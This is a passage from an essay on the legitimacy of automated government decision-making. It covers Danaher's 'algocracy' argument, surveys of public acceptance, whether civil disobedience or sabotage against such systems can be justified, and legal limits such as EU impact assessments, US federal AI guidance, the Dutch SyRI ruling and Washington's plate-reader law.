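Other critics question whether expertise justifies agencies' power. Stone and Mittelstadt hold that it is relevant to how well an agency uses its power but does not settle who should have it. Stiglitz notes in *Delegating for Trust* that if expertise were the whole explanation, it would be puzzling that Congress does not build up more of its own. He thinks trust is part of the answer. If so, Arkansas still had a problem, since people have little reason to trust officials who cannot explain a decision in court. An agency using the accurate benefits model could avoid this problem if it kept enough experienced staff to notice when the model went wrong.

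### Opacity in machines and in people

Arkansas's officials might eventually have learned how their algorithm worked, but Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) is about systems that nobody could fully understand, even with time and goodwill. By "algocracy" he means government organised around algorithms that structure and limit how people take part in public decisions, not machines seizing power.

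1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far they can do either.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses. People used to shelve similar items together. Amazon's software assigns each item to wherever there is space, which is more efficient, but workers cannot find anything without the software's directions. They know what the system is for and still depend on it completely. Danaher fears that the same dependence could develop in public administration as governments adopt useful systems one by one.

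Danaher does not require citizens to follow every calculation a system makes, but he thinks knowing its general purpose is not enough. A disabled claimant would need to know which facts counted against her and be able to argue that they should not have. He gives three reasons why this is difficult: companies and governments keep their systems secret, learning systems develop rules that nobody wrote down, and each new program depends on many older ones. If only specialists can review the system, power passes from the algorithm to the specialists, which he does not consider much of an improvement.

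Human officials are opaque too. A caseworker may not know why she believed one claimant and doubted another, and she may think of the reasons she writes down only after deciding. The Colorado social workers, for example, explained away any risk score they disagreed with. Deference to experts is not new either. Caputo (2025) observes that administrative law already governs agencies that know more about their subjects than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them.

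Human officials are also biased. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities by reducing the role of intuition, and that some members of the majority may dislike this because they expect human officials to favour them. Danaher does not fully accept the argument, because programmers can build their own biases into a system and historical data can contain old ones. But biases are often easier to find in a model than in a caseworker, who would soon notice being tested. An auditor can run 1,000 claims through a model twice, changing only the applicant's race, and count how many decisions change.

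Nobody can read a caseworker's mind, but a claimant's lawyer can question her under oath, and a manager can discipline her. Governments have spent a long time building hearings, written reasons and appeals around officials like her. An opaque model with the same safeguards and regular audits might be no less legitimate than an opaque caseworker. Danaher's argument is strongest where an agency removes the safeguards along with the caseworker, as Michigan did when it seized people's wages without letting them contest the accusations against them.

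### What surveys show about acceptance

People's willingness to accept AI in government depends heavily on which use of it pollsters describe. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. About 70 per cent said it should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in government benefit claims, while about 60 per cent said it should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. Many people must have given both answers, which is consistent if they think of fraud detection as a task and governing as something else. But Pew did not specify who would act on the suspected fraud, and MiDAS both searched for fraud and punished people for it.

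Europeans have given seemingly conflicting answers about whether AI should govern. In 2019 IE University in Spain found that 25 per cent of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021 it asked about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to an AI with access to citizens' data, and 51 per cent were in favour. Opinion may have changed in two years, but some respondents to the second question may also have wanted fewer politicians. Neither question mentioned who would design the AI or how voters could remove it.

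Safeguards affect how comfortable people are with AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked people in Britain what would make them more comfortable with it. In their 2025 report, 72 per cent chose laws and regulation, up from 62 per cent two years earlier.

In their experiment *Governing Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin gave people short descriptions of public decisions and varied the importance of the decision, the data, the errors and the amount of human oversight. Adding human oversight made automated decisions seem more legitimate even when they were likely to contain significant errors. An agency could therefore win acceptance by putting a person in the process without improving the decisions.

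Stone and Mittelstadt give further reasons to separate acceptance from justification. People stop questioning an institution once it becomes part of daily life, and they tend to think of computers as objective. They may also lack important facts. Volkswagen, for example, had a good reputation until the public learned that it had cheated on emissions tests. A national survey also has a more basic limitation, because most of its respondents will never claim the benefit. If 70 per cent of the public accepted the benefits model and 65 per cent of claimants rejected it, both figures could be accurate, but neither would show whether anyone had authorised the model, because answering a pollster is not the same as consenting or voting.

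Acceptance is still worth having. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that regulators should aim for accepted legitimacy as well as safety. He warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, because people also care who makes the rules, whether they can understand the reasons and whether they can challenge the result. His remedies include public rulebooks, plain-language reasons and impartial review. These would also help meet Lazar's standards, so an agency that adopted them sincerely would have a better claim to rule and a better chance of cooperation.

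### When resisting is right

Lazar holds that if someone has authority to govern, the people they govern have a duty not to resist. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Arthur Applbaum thinks a legitimate authority can change people's legal and moral position without obliging them to obey. On his view, an agency might be entitled to cut a claimant's benefit even though she has no duty to cooperate.

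A system's lack of authority does not justify every kind of resistance to it. The writer Evgeny Morozov has called for people to sabotage systems that make decisions for them and so threaten democracy. Danaher replies that algorithms are too widespread and too well hidden for sabotage to work across government, and that it would sacrifice benefits such as catching tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss.

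The best-known defence of breaking the law in a democracy is in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change the law or government policy. He argued that it can be justified under certain conditions in a nearly just society, where protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice and show their respect for law by accepting the penalty.

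1. The injustice is serious and clear, such as the denial of equal liberties or of fair opportunity.
2. The protesters have already tried ordinary political and legal means in good faith, and these have failed.
3. If many groups have an equally good case, they hold back enough to avoid a breakdown of order that would harm everyone.

Suppose 200 claimants break a law that requires them to use the model's forms. They sign a public statement explaining why and accept the fines. If the agency had refused to hear appeals, and their petitions and lawsuits had failed, they would have a good case under Rawls's conditions. Their case would be weaker if they objected only to the size of the benefit, because Rawls thought economic injustice was usually harder to establish than a denial of basic rights. Someone who secretly wrecked the agency's servers would not count as civilly disobedient.

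The philosopher Candice Delmas thinks this leaves out too much. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she argues that the principles people cite for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to support just institutions, can also require them to resist injustice. They may sometimes use "uncivil" means, including covert, destructive or deliberately offensive acts. Americans who hid people escaping from slavery had to act in secret to avoid giving them away. Carmille's slow work on the register of Jews also had to be secret. Delmas does not excuse every act with a good motive, and she expects resisters to respect other people's interests, above all their lives and safety.

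Delmas's historical cases are persuasive, but they involved extreme injustice. In a working democracy, resisters are more likely to be mistaken. Open protesters have to defend their reasons, and someone may persuade them that they are wrong, whereas a saboteur can act on a false rumour without hearing anyone challenge it. Sabotage also overrides the equal say of fellow citizens. Delmas can answer that this equality is already missing where the authorities ignore a minority or hide what a system does, as they did with Robodebt's victims.

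Another objection is that destructive resistance provokes a backlash. The political scientist Omar Wasow, in *Agenda Seeding* (2020), studied black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that nonviolent ones moved white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans and demands for order. Disabling a computer is very different from a riot that injures people, so the finding does not easily apply to sabotage, but resisters who hope to change policy have to consider it.

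Sabotage may also harm innocent people. If saboteurs destroyed one week's claims at the disability agency, about 190 people would have to wait for money they might need for food. If they permanently disabled the model and the old caseworkers returned, about 700 more claimants a year would receive wrong decisions. The saboteurs might still be right that nobody had authorised the model, but to justify disabling it they would have to show that ending its unauthorised rule was worth those 700 mistakes, and that a lawsuit or an open refusal could not have ended it.

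## Rules that let the public refuse or limit an automated system

Sabotage is harder to justify where people have a lawful way to stop a system. Governments have created several kinds of rules to limit automated systems, from impact assessments before a system starts to expiry dates that end it. Most let people correct a decision or improve a system, but few let anyone refuse the system.

### Impact assessments in Europe

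Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public bodies, before they first use a high-risk AI system, to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits. According to *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-risk AI Systems*, an online copy of the amended article, the assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, how the system could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the public body will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

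The agency writes the assessment itself and sends the results to a national regulator. Article 27 does not require the agency to consult the people affected, and gives neither them nor the regulator a veto. An agency could write that its model might wrongly cut off hundreds of disabled people, describe its safeguards and go ahead.

Nobody knows yet whether these assessments will stop anything, because the duty to carry them out has not begun. The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for uses such as benefits to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner. An agency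 that installs a benefits model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules apply.

### American guidance on high-impact AI

US federal agencies must already follow a similar rule. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House budget office memo known as M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test these systems, assess their effects and monitor them. Since 3 April 2026 they have had to stop using any that do not comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements.

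The public has little power under the memo. Agencies must accept feedback "where appropriate" and use it in their decisions, but the memo only recommends methods such as hearings and surveys. It also says it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not sue an agency just for ignoring the memo. The memo lists deliberate evasion, along with inaccurate output, as something that makes AI riskier, not as a form of feedback.

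The deadline seems to have stopped a few systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs had retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, while 90 remained in operation. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. Agencies also retire software for other reasons, so the memo may not explain all of these changes. The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two systems, which exempted them. The Department of Homeland Security, whose agents use a facial recognition app, had not published an update.

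Agencies decide for themselves which of their AI uses to label high-impact. In the 2025 inventory of about 3,600 federal uses, 12 per cent had the label, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although the memo presumes that their categories are. That is about one for every four uses with the label. Many agencies said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

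Friedler's test fits the evidence better, because recommendations made bail judges much more lenient in borderline cases even though the judges made every decision themselves. But the government has been moving away from that test. In August 2026 its personnel office said that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

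M-25-21 also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule, so the memo would not apply if a federal agency copied it. Robodebt caused its damage with simple division, so complexity is a poor guide to which systems need limits.

### Cities that require a council vote

Some American cities let elected councillors refuse a system before the police buy it. Since 2016 more than 20 cities and counties, including Seattle, Oakland and San Diego, have passed surveillance ordinances. Typically, an agency that wants a new surveillance technology must publish a policy for its use and a report on its likely effects, hold a public hearing and win the council's approval. The agency's request starts this process, so residents don't have to discover the purchase themselves.

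San Diego passed its ordinance after police began using footage from cameras in the city's "smart" streetlights. The council had approved the streetlights in 2016, mainly to save energy, with little discussion of the cameras. After residents campaigned against the streetlights, the mayor had the cameras switched off in 2020, and the council adopted the ordinance in 2022. Yet in 2023 the council approved new streetlight cameras with plate readers, over the objections of the city's own privacy board. The ordinance had given opponents a hearing and made councillors answerable for the decision, but it did not stop the cameras. The council voted to shut them off only in 2026, when opposition to Flock had spread across the country.

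San Francisco's 2019 ordinance, which banned city agencies from using face recognition, is a clearer case of a limit that worked. But in 2024 voters approved a measure that lets the police try other new surveillance technologies for up to a year before submitting a policy. Supporters of a public veto have to accept that the public may not use it. Such ordinances may also have prevented purchases that police chiefs never proposed because they expected to lose, but those are hard to count.

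### Human review and opt-outs

Once a system is running, European law gives the individual more power than American guidance does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for governments, because a parliament can use it to permit an automated benefits system.

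Courts have read "solely" fairly broadly. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled against Uber over drivers' accounts it had deactivated for suspected fraud, because Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions. The same year the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. So an agency can't always avoid Article 22 by having an official sign off on a score.

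Article 22 mostly stops individual decisions, not whole systems. If a model makes 500 wrong decisions and 50 of the people affected get theirs corrected, the other 450 decisions still stand. The quality of the review also matters, because a reviewer who sees only the model's own report may do as badly as the bail judges did.

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and then loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so they would cover many disability claims. In other cases a person can ask for human review but usually can't insist that a human make the original decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting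 the EU's Article 22 to list when automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them.

An opt-out lets people refuse in advance. In its guidance, the Biden administration told federal agencies to let people choose a human alternative to some AI systems where practicable. M-25-21 replaced that guidance, and its minimum requirements include no general opt-out. It provides for a choice only in pilot programmes, and only "when possible".

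A right to opt out can help the public delay a government scheme. In 2021, England's health service planned to collect patients' records from family doctors for research and planning. More than a million people opted out in a single month, and the government postponed the scheme indefinitely. Doctors and privacy groups were also campaigning against it, and the scheme would have shared data, not made decisions about patients. But officials could see from the opt-outs how many people objected, with each person counted once, and nobody had to break anything or submit false data.

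Opting out works only where a system can leave someone out. A plate reader has to read a car's plate before it can tell whether the owner has opted out. For cameras in the street, the public has to rely on limits that apply to everyone.

### Washington's plate-reader law

Washington State set limits on license plate readers in 2026. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 10 and the House 84 to 10, and it took effect on 30 March. Its sponsor, Senator Yasmin Trudeau, spoke of a duty to "respond to community concerns", according to Washington Senate Democrats' *License plate surveillance bill passes Senate* (2026). Government Technology counted at least 23 other states that had regulated plate readers since 2007.

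The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) limits police use of the cameras to purposes such as finding stolen cars, missing people and suspects in more serious crimes. It forbids using them for immigration enforcement or to track protests, and bans collecting data at schools, places of worship, courts and food banks. These rules fit the National Policing Institute's finding that people's support depended heavily on what the cameras were used for.

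Before stopping a car because of an alert, officers must now compare the plate with the camera's image and confirm by other means that the number is in an approved database, unless they have other grounds for the stop. This should catch most misread plates.

Police must delete most data after 21 days. A driver who passes one camera twice a day will have 42 records in the system at any time, compared with 60 under a 30-day limit. In New Hampshire, which requires deletion within three minutes unless there is a match, she would usually have none. According to a policy guide by the American Immigration Council and IRIS, two organisations that work on immigration, the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington called 21 days a compromise, only slightly shorter than the 30 days that had been usual.

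Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages or ask a court to stop it, but drivers can sue only if they find out that someone misused their data. The law requires agencies to record every search and its purpose, and to audit the records each year. Agencies also had to register their systems with the attorney general within 180 days or stop using them. The law exempts the plate data from public-records requests, which keeps a stalker from requesting his former partner's movements but also makes it harder for reporters to check what the cameras collect.

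There is little evidence so far of what the law has stopped. OPB's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026) reports that Flock said it had started to apply the 21-day limit. Trudeau called the law "the floor, not the ceiling". The law gives residents no vote on whether to have cameras, so those who want none still have to persuade their council.

### The court case that ended SyRI

Courts can end a system, as a Dutch court did with SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. Under a law in force from 2014, a city and agencies such as the tax office could ask the social affairs ministry to run SyRI on a neighbourhood.

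1. The agencies supplied records from up to 17 categories, including work, benefits, taxes, debts, housing and education.
2. A central bureau replaced names with codes, combined the records and ran a secret risk model on them. The model might, for example, flag someone who received a single person's benefit at an address where another adult was registered.
3. The ministry examined the flagged cases and decided which ones to report to the agencies for possible investigation.
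4. The reports stayed in a register for up to two years. Nobody automatically told the people in them.

Civil-rights groups sued in 2018, and the trade union FNV joined them. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI law breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Governments may interfere with private life for a legitimate aim if the interference is necessary and proportionate. The judges agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But they found that the law did not make SyRI transparent enough for anyone to check whether the intrusion was justified.

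The government had kept the model secret partly because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. As a result, the court could not tell whether SyRI was biased against poor people or migrants. The risk of bias was serious because the government had used SyRI only in deprived districts. People with false risk reports could not easily contest them, since they might not know the reports existed. The court declared the law invalid, and the government did not appeal.

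SyRI's opponents succeeded where Robodebt's early challengers failed partly because Dutch law let organisations sue on behalf of the public. The organisations did not have to find someone SyRI had falsely flagged, and one judgment covered everyone, as in the German census case. The judges did not ask whether most Dutch people opposed SyRI, but public resistance helped by drawing attention to the case and putting pressure on local politicians. Rotterdam's mayor had already stopped a SyRI project in 2019 after residents and FNV protested.

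The victory came six years after the law took effect, and it left room for a more transparent successor. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data sharing between public bodies, which critics called "Super SyRI". In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policy and resumed using the technology. Courts are good at stopping a system that breaks a rule, but a government can often comply with the ruling and keep most of the system.

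### Expiry dates and contracts

An expiry date ends a system unless its supporters get it renewed. France set one for its trial of software that scanned camera footage for things like abandoned bags and sudden crowd movements around the 2024 Paris Olympics. The law allowed the trial only until 31 March 2025. Parliament voted to extend it, but in April the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because legislators had added it to a bill on a different subject. The government then sought another extension, to the end of 2027. The expiry date at least interrupted the trial, and nobody had to prove that the software had harmed them.

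Expiry dates suit systems whose effects are uncertain, because officials have to produce evidence to keep using them. They are riskier where people depend on the system. If a benefits model expired during a political deadlock and the agency had no staff to replace it, claimants could go unpaid.

Contracts, like expiry dates, can make it easier for the public to end a system, but they can also make it harder. A city that may cancel at any time can act on a vote within weeks. Without that right, it may have to wait, as Two Rivers did while its cameras were covered with bags. Councils could require contracts that let them cancel without giving a reason and oblige the company to switch off the equipment and delete the data by a fixed date.

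### Rules that the public writes

Most of these rules limit a system after officials have chosen its purpose. Abiri proposes that public institutions write the rules for important AI systems in the first place. He calls one version "public constitutional AI", in which a legislature or agency adopts principles for a model, publishes its reasons and regularly revises the principles. People could petition for changes, and officials would have to respond. Appeals would have short, published deadlines, and an agency could not reject an appeal by staying silent.

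Abiri also wants a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed. Such a register might have ended Robodebt sooner, because lawyers could have used it to cite the tribunal's earlier rulings, which were unpublished, in every new case.

Abiri's proposal aims mainly at accepted legitimacy, and some of his own evidence shows why that is dangerous. He cites a Chinese study in which following legal forms made policies seem more legitimate, even online censorship, although courts were not independent and people had no guaranteed rights. A government could therefore win acceptance by publishing rulebooks and holding consultations without giving anyone the power to change the system. Abiri recognises this, and insists that reviewers must have access to the records and their decisions must lead to remedies. Stone and Mittelstadt add that finding a way to legitimise a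 system does not oblige anyone to keep it, and that abolition will often be more appropriate. A petition process should therefore let people ask for the system to end as well as for better rules.

Abiri cites the Biden administration's guidance as an example of regulators starting to require public consultation. The Trump administration replaced that guidance with a single memo, which is a good reason to require consultation by statute.

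### Using resistance to trigger a review

Abiri regards resistance as a sign that people never authorised a system, don't understand its reasons or can't contest its decisions. A government could go further by monitoring complaints, overrides, evasion and damage, and opening a review whenever one of them changed sharply. This would help with a problem that recurred in Australia and Michigan, where officials had plenty of warning but nothing obliged them to act on it.

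Suppose an agency averages 100 complaints a month and must open a review when it gets 130 in a month. If people complain independently and nothing has changed, chance alone will trigger a review about once every 36 years. If a fault raises the average to 150, the agency will reach the threshold in about 95 per cent of months. The rule would catch a large fault quickly with few false alarms. But 30 people could also trigger a review by agreeing to complain in the same month, so reaching the threshold doesn't show that anything is wrong with the system.

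| Indicator | Innocent reason for a rise | Who could inflate it | What the review should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and appeals | News coverage, or a cut in benefits | An organised campaign | Check a random sample of decisions |
| Overrides | New staff who dislike the tool | Officials | Compare overridden cases with similar accepted ones |
| Evasion | Higher fines, or less chance of getting caught | People who profit from it | Survey people anonymously about their reasons |
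| Damage | A few determined vandals | One person | Poll residents and audit how officials use the system |

The main danger is that the rule would reward sabotage. If damage automatically suspended a system, a single person could switch off any camera network, whatever the rest of the city wanted. Groups would soon learn that they could stop a system faster by damaging it than by petitioning.

A public complaint can trigger an inquiry without deciding its outcome. American car-safety regulators already work this way. Anyone can petition them to investigate a suspected defect, but the petition does not itself order a recall. The regulators are supposed to accept or reject it within 120 days and publish their reasons if they reject it. Similarly, the European Union's 2026 regulation lets its AI Office demand information or inspect a company after a complaint, before opening a formal investigation.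 That power covers only certain systems, such as those whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. National regulators remain responsible for most public agencies.

An inquiry should rely on evidence that the people who triggered it cannot control. If reviewers read 400 randomly chosen decisions and find that 5 per cent are wrong, the true error rate is probably within about two percentage points of that figure. Thirty coordinated complaints or a broken camera would not change the result. An inquiry into a camera network would also need a random poll of residents and a check of whether an elected body had approved the system, because accuracy is only part of the question.

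This weakens the incentive for sabotage but does not remove it. Suppose getting rid of a camera network is worth $1,000 to a man who hates it, and the risk of prosecution is as bad for him as losing $200. If damage automatically ended the network, he would have good reason to cut down a camera. If damage only opens an inquiry, and the inquiry has a 5 per cent chance of ending a sound system, his expected gain is $50, which is less than the $200 risk. But if the network is badly run and the inquiry has an 80 per cent chance of ending it, his expected gain is $800, which is more than the risk.

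It should therefore be at least as easy to start the inquiry lawfully as through sabotage. If 200 signatures would open the same inquiry, someone who can find 200 people who agree with him gains nothing from sabotage that he couldn't get from a petition. If he can't find them, the council could reasonably leave damage out of the triggers and treat it as a police matter, since complaints, overrides and evasion are harder for one person to inflate and more likely to reveal a fault. It would still be sensible to ask why the attacks had started.

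Agencies could also manipulate the indicators. A manager who knows that overrides trigger a review may discourage staff from making them, and an agency can cut complaints by hiding the complaint form. An outside body should therefore count overrides and complaints, and a sudden rise or fall in either should trigger a review. Because even accurate counts miss people who can't complain, the government would also need to check a random sample of decisions on a fixed schedule.

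Someone has to decide whether the system keeps running during an inquiry. In her argument about the 1983 census, Gisela Wild compared the harm of stopping a lawful system with the harm of continuing an unlawful one. An agency could keep collecting evidence of suspected overpayments but stop demanding the money until the inquiry ended, since it could still collect genuine debts later. Switching off a speed camera outside a school for six months is harder to justify, because any resulting deaths would be irreversible.
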